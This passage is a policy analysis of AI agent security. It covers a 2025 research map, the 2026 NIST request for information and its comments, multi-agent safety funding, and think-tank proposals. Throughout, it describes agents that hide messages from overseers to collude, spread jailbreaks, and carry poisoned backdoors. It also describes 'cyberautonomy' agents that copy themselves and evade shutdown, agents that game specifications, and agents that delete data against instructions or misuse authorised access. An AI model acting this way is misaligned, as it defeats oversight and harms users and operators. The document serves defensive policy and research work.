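One project would recognise such agents by their outward behaviour. An agent breaking into a network has to call tools and services, and the order and frequency of those calls might reveal it as an attacker. Researchers would run prototype attack agents in a sandbox (an isolated test system), record what they did and build detectors that distinguish them from legitimate agents. The map labels this as both research and engineering. The project is in tension with the warning that agents don't behave predictably, and Nichols and colleagues concede that lessons from one set of attackers may not apply to the next.

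Detecting collusion between agents is a research need. Suppose three agents each send out a third of the price list, in messages that look harmless on their own. A monitor would have to compare all three agents' messages to detect the leak. Engineers who run large networks already have methods for collecting and correlating data from many machines, but agents on a legitimate project also exchange messages and divide up work. Researchers would need to work out which channels colluding agents might use, and what harm they could do through each, before anyone could build a useful detector.

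Workshop participants' one recommendation for all three pillars was a shared environment for testing agents. Developers now test their agents in different settings, which makes the results hard to compare. Participants wanted realistic copies of the systems that agents will work in, open to any developer or easy to reproduce. AgentDojo already simulates an office and a bank, but accurate models of industrial systems, such as power grid controls, are hard to obtain. Realism also matters because an agent that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in real use.

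### A list without a budget or an order

Nichols and colleagues name no funder, budget or deadline for any of this, so the map is only a proposal. They also say that the workshop set no priorities, although the questions for the final session included which obstacles were exceptionally important, which were easy, and what the first step should be. The map therefore shows funders many projects they could support but gives them very little help in deciding which to fund first.

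The links between projects suggest a partial order. A bill of materials needs versioning, and a reputation score needs a reliable way to tell agents apart, a subject NIST later took up in its standards work. Experiments on collusion and several other problems would benefit from the shared test environment. This is a reasonable case for funding identifiers and test environments before most of the other projects.

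A public funder also needs to know which security work companies will neglect. Nichols and colleagues leave that question for a future meeting, where they want participants to identify tasks that are critical for security but unlikely to become products.

The omission matters more because a vendor helped write the map. Palo Alto Networks gains when customers believe that agents create dangers their old tools can't handle. The company is open about the commercial side in its blog post, which says the idea that ready-made products for securing agents are scarce is "becoming outdated". The map itself doesn't read like marketing. It calls for an open communication protocol with built-in security and a test environment that competitors could use, and it warns that competition gives companies little reason to put security first. However, several projects would deploy more AI agents to guard against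 the existing ones, and such guards are a natural product for a security company. Those may be good ideas, but an official should ask for evidence that the guards work and that attackers can't hijack them too.

### An agenda that starts from interactions

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025), which appeared a month before the map, starts with the interactions between agents. The map starts with the parts of a single agent, and its method can't cover every outside agent that this one might meet. Schroeder de Witt, an engineering researcher at Oxford, defines multi-agent security as the study of threats that arise or grow worse when agents interact, whether they exchange messages or change something they share, such as a market.

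In his opening example, two agents with hidden backdoors post on a message board. Their posts look innocent to an overseer, but the agents hide messages in them (a technique called steganography) to coordinate a deception of a human user. Testing either agent alone might reveal nothing wrong. Harm can also spread between agents, for example when one passes on a text that disables the safety training of the next.

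Schroeder de Witt argues that part of this risk comes from agents' use of free-form language, which lets them cooperate on unfamiliar tasks but also gives them room to hide messages. Allowing only fixed message formats would remove much of that room but make the agents less useful. Nobody has yet measured how much a given restriction improves security or reduces performance, and he makes this trade-off a central research question.

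The two documents are compatible. Nichols and colleagues list the Oxford paper as related work and thank its author, but collusion is one of their 38 projects. The map is more practical for a company installing an email assistant. The Oxford agenda will matter more as agents with different owners start dealing with one another. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a Schmidt Sciences call for research proposals, says such dealings are only beginning to emerge and that in most current cases one party controls a team of agents.

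### The funding that followed

Schmidt Sciences has since funded research on interacting agents. According to Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025), Schroeder de Witt is one of 28 academics who will share more than $18 million. He plans to establish when hidden coordination between agents cannot be detected, and to design protocols that stay safe even then.

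In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a funding call devoted to the subject, with up to $10 million offered jointly with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA, and support from Google.org. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists grants of up to $300,000, and larger ones of up to $1 million, for projects lasting one to two years. The full fund would cover ten projects at the maximum grant size. Schmidt Sciences manages the call, which closed on 8 August. The partners promised decisions in the autumn, but no public list of winners had turned up by early December.

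Like the map, the call covers agent identity, reputation and the detection of collusion. Schmidt Sciences also treats the shortage of realistic, reproducible test environments as the first bottleneck, a kind of ordering the map lacked. It names three papers as the call's inspiration, including ARIA's plan for its own programme, but not the map. Schmidt Sciences helped to produce both documents, so the map probably had some influence on the call, though the call contains no direct evidence of it. The call's topics don't include bills of materials or versioning, which the map presents as engineering work.

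The call for proposals has a manager and funding, but its research questions are only guidance, and applicants propose their own deliverables. It will count as a programme once the grants specify what recipients must produce.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) has a clearer connection to the Oxford agenda, which it lists as further reading. ARIA plans an arena where agents must complete tasks without breaking their security rules while red teams try to make them fail. The arena resembles the map's shared test environment but adds prizes. A separate 2026 Schmidt Sciences call on the science of trustworthy AI offered grants of up to $5 million, but it funded research on risks from frontier AI in general.

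Schmidt Sciences also has a pilot programme on how agents communicate and coordinate. Its *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform the pilot has produced for studying how groups of agents develop their own ways of communicating. Elias Stengel-Eskin of the University of Texas at Austin and Simon Kirby of the University of Edinburgh lead the project. It meets the definition of a programme because it has a responsible body, staff and a stated deliverable. The work could eventually help detect collusion, since a monitor that can't understand agents' messages will struggle to tell collusion from legitimate coordination.

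## The American government's 2026 request for information on agent security

On 8 January 2026, seven months after the research map appeared, CAISI, the US government's AI centre at NIST, published a request for information that put many of the same questions to the public. The agency first had to define "agent" and decide which dangers to leave to others.

### How CAISI described the problem

In the notice, NIST defines an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that gives it tools to take "a range of discretionary actions". Larger systems may contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. The definition lists parts, as the 2025 map does, but the word "discretionary" means the model must also have some choice about what to do. A program that has a model write a summary and then always emails it to the same address would probably not qualify.

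NIST asked for comments only on agents that can affect "external state", meaning they can make persistent changes outside themselves. The employee's assistant qualifies because it can send mail. The notice is unclear on whether an assistant that can only read web pages qualifies too. Its developer doesn't intend it to change anything, but an attacker can make it leak a secret by getting it to open a specially made web address.

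NIST set aside flaws that agents share with other software, such as weak login systems, and named three classes of risk that come from the model:

- Adversarial data. This class covers prompt injection and data poisoning.
- Backdoors that someone deliberately planted in the model.
- Uncompromised models. Nobody has attacked the model, but its behaviour still threatens confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data stays correct) or availability (people can reach their data and systems). One example is specification gaming, in which a model meets the letter of its goal while defeating the purpose.

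The classes overlap, since poisoned training data is one way to plant a backdoor. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, an announcement published four days later, groups data poisoning with insecure models instead of with prompt injection. The inclusion of uncompromised models matters more than this overlap, because security agencies mostly defend systems against attackers, and no attacker is involved when an assistant sends out the price list to please a supplier. By calling that a security risk, NIST made it a subject for security standards and research, when it might otherwise have been treated only as a quality complaint to the vendor.

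### What the request left out

NIST did not want general comments on generative AI security or on chatbots that only look up documents. It also excluded the use of agents for cyberattacks, and pointed instead to separate draft guidelines for AI model developers on misuse.

Guidelines for developers are of little use to a company under attack. If a stranger's agent sends the employee a thousand versions of its email, her company will want to know how to recognise such an agent and how to warn other companies about it. Nichols and colleagues included questions like these in their map, but CAISI did not ask about them. The limit on the request's scope is also hard to apply in practice. If an attacker hijacks the employee's assistant and uses it to break into a supplier's network, the request covers the hijacking but may not cover the break-in.

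NIST's decision to set aside ordinary software flaws drew some resistance. TechNet (2026), which represents technology executives, reported that many of the most consequential weaknesses arise where the parts of an agent connect. For example, companies expose passwords and access keys to the agent, or don't check whether the agent is allowed to take an action. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) named unsafe configuration as one of its four main concerns, along with rogue actions, leaks of sensitive data and tampering with models. NIST had a good reason for its limit, because it already publishes guidance on ordinary flaws. But prompt injection does far more damage when the hijacked agent has carelessly set permissions, so the two problems are hard to study separately.

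### Twenty-four questions

The request contains 24 lettered questions in five groups. NIST first asked how threats to agents differ from those facing ordinary software, whether they discourage adoption, and what changes when several agents work together. The second group covers defences in the model, the surrounding system and human oversight, including how mature they are and where standard cybersecurity practice doesn't suit agents.

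In the third group of questions, NIST asked how to assess a particular agent's security, what documentation a model's developer should give to companies that build on the model, and which disclosures might create new weaknesses. The fourth group covers the agent's surroundings, such as ways to limit where it can act, undo what it has done and monitor it while complying with privacy law. The last group covers policy questions about government help, other countries' approaches and which areas are "critical" for research.

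NIST asked respondents with limited time to answer nine questions first. None of the nine comes from the last group, which includes the questions on research, so a company could answer them all without mentioning research. The request is therefore a better source on current threats and defences than on what the government should fund.

### Counting the comments

Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported from the official public docket that more than 930 organisations and individuals had commented. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a survey by Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) for the Technology Policy Institute, counts only the comments they judged substantive, which number over 80.

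The survey does not explain how its comments were selected. It links to filings from about 70 organisations, with docket numbers as high as 535, so it probably leaves out several hundred public comments. NIST had promised to post every relevant comment it received by the deadline, so duplicates and irrelevant submissions may account for much of the remaining gap between 535 and 930.

Most of the filings that Wallsten and Oh Lam list come from companies and trade bodies, many of which sell agents or products to secure them. Any wide agreement reported among commenters is therefore mainly agreement within the industry.

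### Extending the rules that exist

The most common position in the survey was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one for agents. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade bodies took this view. NIST already publishes a large catalogue of security controls for information systems, and a control overlay would state which of them apply to agents and how. For instance, an overlay might extend a rule about staff accounts to the login token that an employee's AI assistant uses.

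The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, called agents an evolution of AI rather than a new paradigm, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary of its filing. TechNet wanted NIST's general framework for AI risk to cover agents' permissions, credentials, memory and logs. Extending existing frameworks is convenient for large firms that already follow them, but it is also sensible, since useful controls such as least privilege are decades old.

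An overlay can only adapt existing controls, so it can't supply a reliable way for a model to distinguish instructions from data. The Frontier Model Forum similarly told NIST that conventional controls can govern an agent's tools and surroundings but weren't designed for risks in the model or its scaffolding.

### Identity, and who gets to charge for it

TechNet called the lack of consistent agent identification one of the most significant barriers to secure adoption. A company often can't establish which agent is acting, who deployed it and on whose behalf, especially when the agent works across several organisations. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* describes the workarounds in use, including manually managed access lists and unsigned credentials.

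The Better Identity Coalition, whose filing the Center for Cybersecurity Policy also summarises, said that websites' bot detectors are meant to block automation, so they cannot recognise an agent that a customer has authorised. The coalition wants credentials that tie an agent to a person and let that person delegate one task without handing over their login.

Anthropic (2026) supported identification but warned that the companies that run internet infrastructure could block or charge agents that identify themselves by default. Developers who are open about their agents would then do worse than those who disguise them. TechNet had the same worry and asked for protection against "pay to play" schemes, in which developers need costly certificates or a place in a private registry before anyone trusts their agents.

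Both have an interest in cheap access to other people's websites. Even so, the incentive problem is real, because few developers will volunteer for a scheme that only brings penalties. A website owner may also have good reasons to block unknown agents by default and to pay another company to do it. Anthropic argues that the owner should make that choice directly, which is reasonable for a large retailer but demanding for the owner of a small shop.

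### Restricting and watching the agent

Companies recommended least privilege and isolation more than any other defences. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, wanted each agent to run in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Cognition considered containers, the lighter and more common alternative, insufficient because they share the core of the host computer's operating system.

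Anthropic described four layers at which a company can apply controls: the model, its tools, the scaffolding and the environment in which the agent runs. Like Perplexity, it argued for safeguards outside the model. It also pointed out that permissions can cover only part of what a tool can do. For example, an agent may need to read only some emails or pay only certain recipients.

Several respondents considered monitoring essential but immature, partly because there are no good standards for what an agent's logs should contain. Elastic, a software company, proposed a security centre that learns an agent's normal behaviour, isolates the agent when it acts suspiciously and reverses what it did. The centre could restore a deleted file if there was a backup, but it could not undo sending an email.

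NIST asked specifically about undoing or negating unwanted actions. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications firms, described rollback as returning an AI system to an earlier state and negation as the way models handle negative words. Neither would recover a payment that an agent had made. This is one filing among hundreds, but it is a reason to be careful about treating the number of comments as a measure of expertise.

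CCIA wanted to require human approval only for consequential actions, such as financial transfers. Anthropic reported that experienced users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupted the agent more often. It concluded that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. It recommended making agents easier to follow and interrupt instead of adding more requests for permission.

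The finding is useful for describing how people behave, but it doesn't show whether they catch the errors that matter. A programmer who interrupts a bad edit can restore the file, but someone who notices a fraudulent transfer halfway through a task may already be too late. Interruption therefore can't replace approval for irreversible actions.

### The case for voluntary guidance

Nearly every trade body wanted NIST's guidance to remain voluntary, though NIST isn't a regulator and had no power to make it mandatory. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked for technology-neutral guidance with practical examples.

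TechNet and CCIA both wanted the government to specify the results a secure agent should achieve and let companies choose the methods. They cited aviation, where regulators have moved from uniform requirements towards rules based on performance and risk. The comparison supports flexible rules but not voluntary ones, because aviation regulators can enforce theirs. Performance rules also require a way to measure performance, and Anthropic told NIST that there is no agreed measure for agent security. Until there is one, each company can claim to meet a target such as "robust against prompt injection" by choosing a test it passes.

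Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that the distinction between voluntary and mandatory standards will last. Courts may use a NIST standard to decide whether a company was negligent, insurers may ask about it, and government buyers may require it. TechNet and CCIA themselves asked the government to favour secure products in its purchasing, which could make NIST's guidance mandatory in practice for government suppliers if buyers judged security by it.

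### Disclosure and small developers

CCIA accepted that companies building on a model need clear documentation of its safety limits, but warned that mandatory public disclosure could guide attackers. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the defence company Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, proposed a public database of AI vulnerabilities, like the existing one for ordinary software flaws.

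Much of this disagreement goes away when attack details are separated from test results. CCIA's objection is a good one against releasing attack details, because publishing a working attack would be dangerous, particularly since the Gray Swan contest showed that attacks on one model often work on others. The objection is weak against releasing test results, because publishing how often a model fails after 100 attempts gives an attacker very little, and buyers badly need that figure. A database's operators could tell developers about a flaw first and the public later, as is common for ordinary software.

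The App Association (2026) filed on behalf of small and medium-sized developers. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, it warned that guidance could shut these developers out if it assumes they have the resources of the largest cloud companies. Wallsten and Oh Lam describe the association as the only respondent to raise the effect on competition directly. This slightly overstates the case, because TechNet also warned that identity fees could exclude start-ups and open-source projects. Wallsten and Oh Lam see little risk for now that one firm will control the rules, because respondents came from many parts of the industry. They worry more that NIST will adopt one company's design for agent identity and oblige everyone else to build around it.

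Costs could mount under TechNet's own proposals, which call for companies to test agents before release, retest them after changes, and attack them periodically. Free tools would help, and both TechNet and CCIA recommended Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. But exempting small firms would be a mistake, because an agent with access to a customer's bank account is equally dangerous whoever made it. TechNet's suggestion to base requirements on an agent's autonomy and access is better than basing them on company size.

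### When an authorised agent causes harm

Anthropic argued that NIST's definition of a security incident doesn't fit agents that cause harm while using access they legitimately have. It gave three examples. In the first, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and those from a certain person, meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions, and the agent deletes every email that fits either. In the second, an agent without access to email sends a message by editing a calendar invitation. In the third, an agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read.

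NIST's incident guidance defines an incident using a 2014 law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. The definition includes events that endanger confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". Anthropic objected to this part because the agents arguably had authority, and because the harm often lies in what an agent does rather than in what happens to data. It also noted that all seven example incidents in the guidance begin with an attacker.

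The point about authority is persuasive, because the guidance tells staff to look for signs such as stolen credentials and unauthorised access, and an agent with a valid login shows neither. But Anthropic went too far in claiming that neither part of the test fits its examples. Someone who loses emails she meant to keep has lost the availability of her data. The law's definition also covers violations of security and acceptable-use policies, so a company could forbid its agents to reconstruct salaries and treat any violation as an incident. However, it would have to write that policy in advance, which is difficult because agents are valued for finding routes that people didn't anticipate.

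Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Microsoft also considered the definition a poor fit. TechNet described the same kind of harm but proposed addressing it with identity systems that trace actions to an agent. Tracing helps only after someone has decided that an action deserves investigation, and the definition is meant to guide that decision. The proposal to revise the definition also shows the limits of the industry's preference for overlays, because an overlay would adapt guidance that is based on the definition.

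Officials later moved towards Anthropic's position. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA introduced the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies or controls, including implicit ones. The term could cover the calendar message, even if nobody had thought to forbid it.

### Answers on research

Respondents who answered the research question agreed most about testing. Frontier Model Forum members wanted adversarial tests in highly realistic copies of production systems, and repeatable ways to measure both resistance to injection and reliability. Anthropic complained that each realistic assessment now takes custom engineering, so companies rarely do one and can't compare the results. The 2025 workshop had already recommended a shared test environment, and this agreement among competing companies strengthens the case for funding one.

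TechNet listed six priorities: prompt injection, permissions, evaluation, monitoring, designs that stop one error from causing others, and the security of third-party components. The list covers most of the field and has no ranking or budget, the same weakness as the 2025 map. Anthropic was more specific and considered research on how people use agents after release one of the most valuable priorities, because theoretical threat models often fail to predict which risks matter. Companies hold most of the data for such research, and Anthropic suggested that NIST encourage more of them to publish and help make their findings comparable.

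Researchers at Princeton asked how reliable an agent must be before anyone uses it in critical infrastructure. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the researchers' answer was between 99.9% and 99.999%, or between one failure in 1,000 tasks and one in 100,000. Demonstrating the higher figure would take a very large number of trials that resemble real use.

### The official summary

NIST published its analysis of the comments in May 2026, about ten weeks after the deadline, as report AI 800-5. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that agents present novel threats, that worries about security are a barrier to adoption, and that the fundamentals of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

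This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because NIST had already told respondents that agents carry novel risks that might curb adoption, and people who disagreed had less reason to respond. The finding about adaptation is more informative because it goes against both the view that existing practice is enough and the view that agents need entirely new rules.

Riggs and colleagues record several roles that commenters suggested for government, including offering implementation guidance, helping companies share information and promoting standards. The report doesn't commit the government to any of these, and it assigns no money or deadlines. NIST had gone slightly further in its January announcement, saying that the comments would inform voluntary guidelines and CAISI's own research, but it gave no date for either. Any firmer commitment had to come from NIST's separate work on agent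 standards.

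## What American think tanks have proposed

Companies that answered NIST mostly asked for voluntary guidance built on rules they already follow. Think tanks and advocacy groups wanted the government to do more, including running an incident response team, writing rules for AI developers and paying for research. Three of them answered the January 2026 request: the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which works on defence and technology policy; the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), which concentrates on hostile states; and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works on large-scale risks from advanced AI. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which is aligned with President Trump, published its own brief that May. Two papers from 2025, by Harvard's Belfer Center and the R Street Institute, took opposing positions on how much the government should require.

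### Standards for identifying and observing agents

Most agent security so far protects agents from people. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) think the main problem could become protecting agents from other agents. They wrote the paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which takes no institutional positions.

Hayum and colleagues' most alarming case is "cyberautonomy", an agent's ability to keep running without human involvement. Such an agent would copy itself onto outside computers, earn money online to pay for hosting, improve its own software and evade attempts to shut it down. They consider the minimum abilities for this "not far off". They point to OpenClaw, an open-source platform that spread quickly in early 2026, whose agents keep restarting themselves and acting on a user's behalf. They want CAISI to determine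 which abilities would mark the threshold for cyberautonomy, and to study real agents in partnership with platforms like OpenClaw.

They also cite an experiment on how a jailbreak (a text that disables a model's safety training) could spread through a network of a million agents. The agents met in random pairs, and the jailbreak infected all of them within 27 to 31 rounds. The number of infected agents can at most double each round, so even the fastest possible spread would have taken 20 rounds. Hayum and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are less uniform.

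To help agents decide which others to trust, Hayum and colleagues ask CAISI to promote open standards for agent identity. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which agents use to exchange messages, secures the connection but doesn't show one agent who built the other or which model it runs. The proposed standards would work much like the certificates that let a browser check a website. A developer that serves its model over the internet could sign a statement that the model produced a given response, though it couldn't vouch for scaffolding that a customer wrote. A cloud company could do the same for a downloadable model running on its machines. Nobody could reliably vouch for a model running on its owner's own computer. Hayum and colleagues largely accept that such agents may be kept out of trusted networks, but some companies have told NIST that they fear new gatekeepers.

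An attacker can still hijack an agent that has a valid certificate, and Hayum and colleagues accept that proving an agent hasn't been hijacked may be very difficult. They therefore want CAISI to develop a shared list of suspicious agent behaviours, modelled on MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods.

Investigators can use such a list only if somebody has kept the records. AI companies now attract business customers by promising to store nothing, so Hayum and colleagues suggest voluntary guidelines under which companies would keep data about agents' behaviour, but not the full content, for perhaps 30 days. They identify the problem well, but voluntary guidelines are a weak remedy because a company that keeps records may still lose customers to one that doesn't.

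They do not ask for a specific sum. They argue that public action is needed because, without common frameworks, organisations will either avoid agents or adopt them carelessly until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction.

### Rules for the government's own agents

The main fear of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) is that Russia, China or Iran will turn the U.S. government's AI agents against it. Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026) note in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* that agencies process huge numbers of public submissions and contractors' documents, any of which could carry planted instructions or activate a backdoor.

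Siskind and colleagues draw their best evidence from ClawHub, a marketplace for add-on "skills" that agents can install. A security company found 824 harmful skills among roughly 10,700 there, or about one in 13. Siskind and colleagues don't attribute these to any state. Their Chinese example, BRICKSTORM, is a backdoor in ordinary business infrastructure. It shows that Chinese hackers can stay hidden in a network for a long time, but the submission wrongly treats it as the same technique as hiding a trigger in a model.

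In FDD's submission, Siskind and colleagues argue that most agent failures are failures of authority, meaning that somebody allowed an agent to do something it should never have been able to do. They recommend Idaho National Laboratory's consequence-driven engineering, in which an engineer starts with an outcome that must never happen, traces every route to it, and redesigns the system to close those routes. For an employee's assistant with access to a price list, the outcome would be the list leaving the company, and the routes would include email attachments, message text and shared links. The engineer can do this without knowing whether a hijacking, a backdoor or a misunderstanding would cause the outcome. The method doesn't help with outcomes that nobody thought of, so FDD would combine it with monitoring and human oversight.

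Three of FDD's seven recommendations are mainly for NIST. The most urgent is to finish the control overlays for single agents and groups of agents, and to publish interim rules for agencies already using them. FDD also wants NIST to update its engineering standards and wants federal buyers to require compliance. The purchasing rules would include "least agency", which would give an agent only as much autonomy as its task requires. This differs from least privilege because an assistant might need permission to send email but not the autonomy to send it without asking.

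CAISI would also build a national testing service, with the Energy Department's laboratories as partners, for agencies that can't test agents themselves. Agencies would have to repeat the tests after significant changes to a model or its settings. This is practical because a small agency is unlikely to employ people who can attack an agent well. Siskind and colleagues don't estimate what the service would cost, or say how much research funding they want from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF).

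One proposal would have the Commerce Department require every agency to demand an AI bill of materials from its vendors. The department oversees NIST but doesn't set purchasing rules for other agencies, so the White House budget office or the bodies that write the federal acquisition rules would be a more natural choice. The list of components still needs a standard format, a gap identified in the 2025 research map.

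FDD argues for public action because the government both uses agents and is a target of them, and because its existing security rules were written for software that does only what its programmers specified.

### Rules and research money for developers

AFPI would go further into the private sector. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood discuss model poisoning, hijacking and unprompted misbehaviour, giving the most attention to poisoning by China. They report an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model. The number needed didn't seem to grow with model size, so a developer can't rely on a huge training set to dilute the poison. They also describe a researcher who cheaply planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 by altering public code that DeepSeek later used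 for training.

These cases make poisoning a serious threat, but Crovitz and colleagues go beyond them when they describe models with secret loyalties that quietly sabotage American infrastructure, which they say is possible in theory. Their argument about insiders is weaker. They note that more than 40% of top AI researchers at American companies and institutions took their first degree in China, and that Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services. But where people studied doesn't show who is likely to sabotage a model, and developers can restrict who may alter training data without that information.

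AFPI's boldest recommendation is for Congress to authorise minimum security standards for all large AI developers, covering data centres, staff, training data and audits before release. The 2026 defence authorisation act already tells the Pentagon to develop a security framework for its AI suppliers, but Crovitz and colleagues object that this requirement has no deadline and doesn't cover developers without Pentagon contracts. They also want the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that competing developers may share information about threats without breaking antitrust law. That would cost very little and could matter a great deal, since attacks that work on one company's model often work on another's.

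AFPI is the only one of the six groups to name a sum. It asks Congress for around $50 million a year, through DARPA and NSF, for research in three areas: interpretability (finding out how a model produces its behaviour), control (limiting and monitoring agents that may misbehave) and resistance to attacks. It also proposes prizes for breakthroughs. The Federation of American Scientists published a separate memo on research funding.

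The sum is about five times the one-off fund for multi-agent safety that Google DeepMind and its partners announced in June 2026. Not all of it would count as spending on agent security, because interpretability research covers AI models in general.

Crovitz and colleagues justify public funding by calling this research a public good. If a laboratory publishes a reliable way to detect backdoors, every developer can use it without paying, so each has too little reason to fund the work. This argument is strong for published methods and shared tests but weaker for the security of particular products, since vendors already compete on how well their models resist hijacking.

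R Street's *The Rise of AI Agents*, by Haiman Wong and Tiffany Saade, had made the distinction a year earlier, in May 2025. Wong and Saade accept that companies have strong incentives to secure their own products. They see a "limited but essential" federal role where a risk spans products and nobody is clearly responsible for it, such as poisoned memory or unexpected behaviour among interacting agents. A funder choosing between grant applications would find this narrower argument more useful than AFPI's.

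### Agents that pass one by one

In FLI's *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) objects to current testing. He argues that agents can cause harm together even if each one passes inspection, so a scheme that certifies them separately will approve dangerous systems.

Mallah's main example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents there invented a religion, hired people through unusual channels and created malware. Mallah says no individual agent's designer intended this, but he doesn't discuss how far the agents' owners may have encouraged it, so the episode is suggestive at best.

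The argument still holds without Moltbook. Suppose the employee's company runs two assistants. The first can read the confidential drive and write to a shared folder, but cannot contact anyone outside. The second can read the shared folder and email customers, but cannot open the drive. An inspector who checks each assistant separately will find that neither can leak the price list on its own. But if the first copies the list into the shared folder, the second can send it to a stranger.

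Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the point formally. Let *u*₁ be access to the list, *u*₂ a channel to the outside, and *f* the forbidden outcome, which requires both. Write cl(*X*) for everything that a system starting with the capabilities in *X* can eventually reach. Then

cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁} and cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, but cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}.

The two agents can reach *f* together, but neither can reach it alone. Making each agent better at its own job wouldn't change this, because neither contains a fault. Spera admits that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. He examined 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step with several requirements that had to be met together. This shows that the pattern is common in ordinary work, but the tasks containing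 it aren't necessarily dangerous.

Mallah is right that separate inspections aren't enough. He proposes assessing the whole system, but whether that follows depends on who controls the system.

When one company owns all the agents, it can list what each agent can do and how they connect, then calculate what the set can reach. Spera gives a fast way to do this calculation and has sought to patent the method. The result is only as accurate as the list, so an engineer who forgets a shared folder will get a falsely reassuring result. The company would also have to repeat the calculation whenever it added a tool or an agent.

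The remedy becomes much harder to apply when the agents have different owners. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, separates three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. In each successive situation, the organisation that deployed an agent can use fewer of the available controls. A bank can't inspect a customer's agent before replying to it, and any assessment of "the system" would be out of date once another agent joined.

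Listing dangerous combinations of permissions in advance would also miss some harms, such as those that arise when agents gradually develop a harmful way of coordinating. Mallah says that no validated method exists for predicting or detecting such behaviour, and makes developing one his first research priority. Without such a method, developers could not show that they had met a government requirement to rule it out.

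Whole-system assessment therefore makes sense as a requirement for fixed groups of agents under one owner, and otherwise as a subject for research. As a partial alternative, companies can use fixed controls, such as a mail gateway that checks every outgoing message for confidential files. The gateway would stop an attached price list whichever assistant sent it, and the company wouldn't need to predict how its agents might combine. Mallah supports such controls as the primary defence.

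Mallah's other recommendations fit the open internet better. He wants mandatory reporting of incidents above some threshold of capability or scale, and a dedicated response team for agent incidents, either in the cyber defence agency CISA or run with an industry group. He gives no budget for either. He argues for public action because companies prefer not to disclose their failures and no single company can see the overall pattern. If nobody can test a changing population of agents in advance, investigators have to learn from failures, which requires someone to collect reports from all the organisations involved. This argument for reporting is stronger than the one for universal system tests. However, Mallah doesn't say where the threshold should lie, and if it were too low, the response team could receive thousands of trivial reports.

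### Who should lead, and how much to require

The 2025 papers differ most on how much they would make mandatory. *The Rise of Agentic AI* (Atir, 2025), published by the Belfer Center in June, proposed that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) lead, because no agency had clear authority over agents and OSTP already coordinates science policy across the government. Within six months, the government would create a national registry of agents in critical sectors such as healthcare and finance. Within 18 months, it would require all developers and operators to report incidents, and within three years it would pass a law on liability and safety standards. Agents above a certain level of autonomy would need to earn an "Agentic Safety Mark".

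R Street wanted the White House to have NIST, the Labor Department and industry regulators write voluntary guidelines for each sector. It also wanted CISA to expand information sharing, partly through anonymised incident reports.

OSTP can bring agencies together, which is why FDD later proposed that it run a task force on agents. But OSTP is a small policy office, so another body would have to run the registry and investigate the incidents. The registry also needs a clearer definition of what must be registered. A hospital might start and delete hundreds of copies of an agent in a day, as the disposable agents in the 2025 research map would require, so registering every copy would be unmanageable. It would be manageable to register each product and its permissions instead.

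R Street's sector approach makes sense for everyday rules, because a hospital regulator knows better than a White House official which mistakes could kill a patient. It is less convincing for incident reporting. Anonymity would make some companies more willing to report, but they could still leave out their most embarrassing failures without anyone knowing.

### Faster adoption or proof first

These groups disagree mainly over whether security is a way to speed up adoption or a condition that agents must meet first. The White House had already chosen speed in its March 2026 cyber strategy, which pledged to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*.

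Writing for AFPI, Crovitz and colleagues similarly argue that companies and agencies are missing out on useful agents because they worry about security, and that voluntary guidance would give them "the confidence they need". They cite a statement by CAISI and remarks by a Labor Department official in support. They also mention an agent that deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions, and another that began deleting the inbox of a senior AI safety researcher at Meta, who had to run to her computer to stop it.

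These incidents complicate the argument, because if organisations hold back from using agents that sometimes delete databases, their caution is reasonable. Guidance that raised their confidence without lowering the risk would make things worse. AFPI concedes that current defences against hijacking aren't robust. The research funding it proposes might improve them, but probably not as quickly as new guidance could encourage people to use agents.

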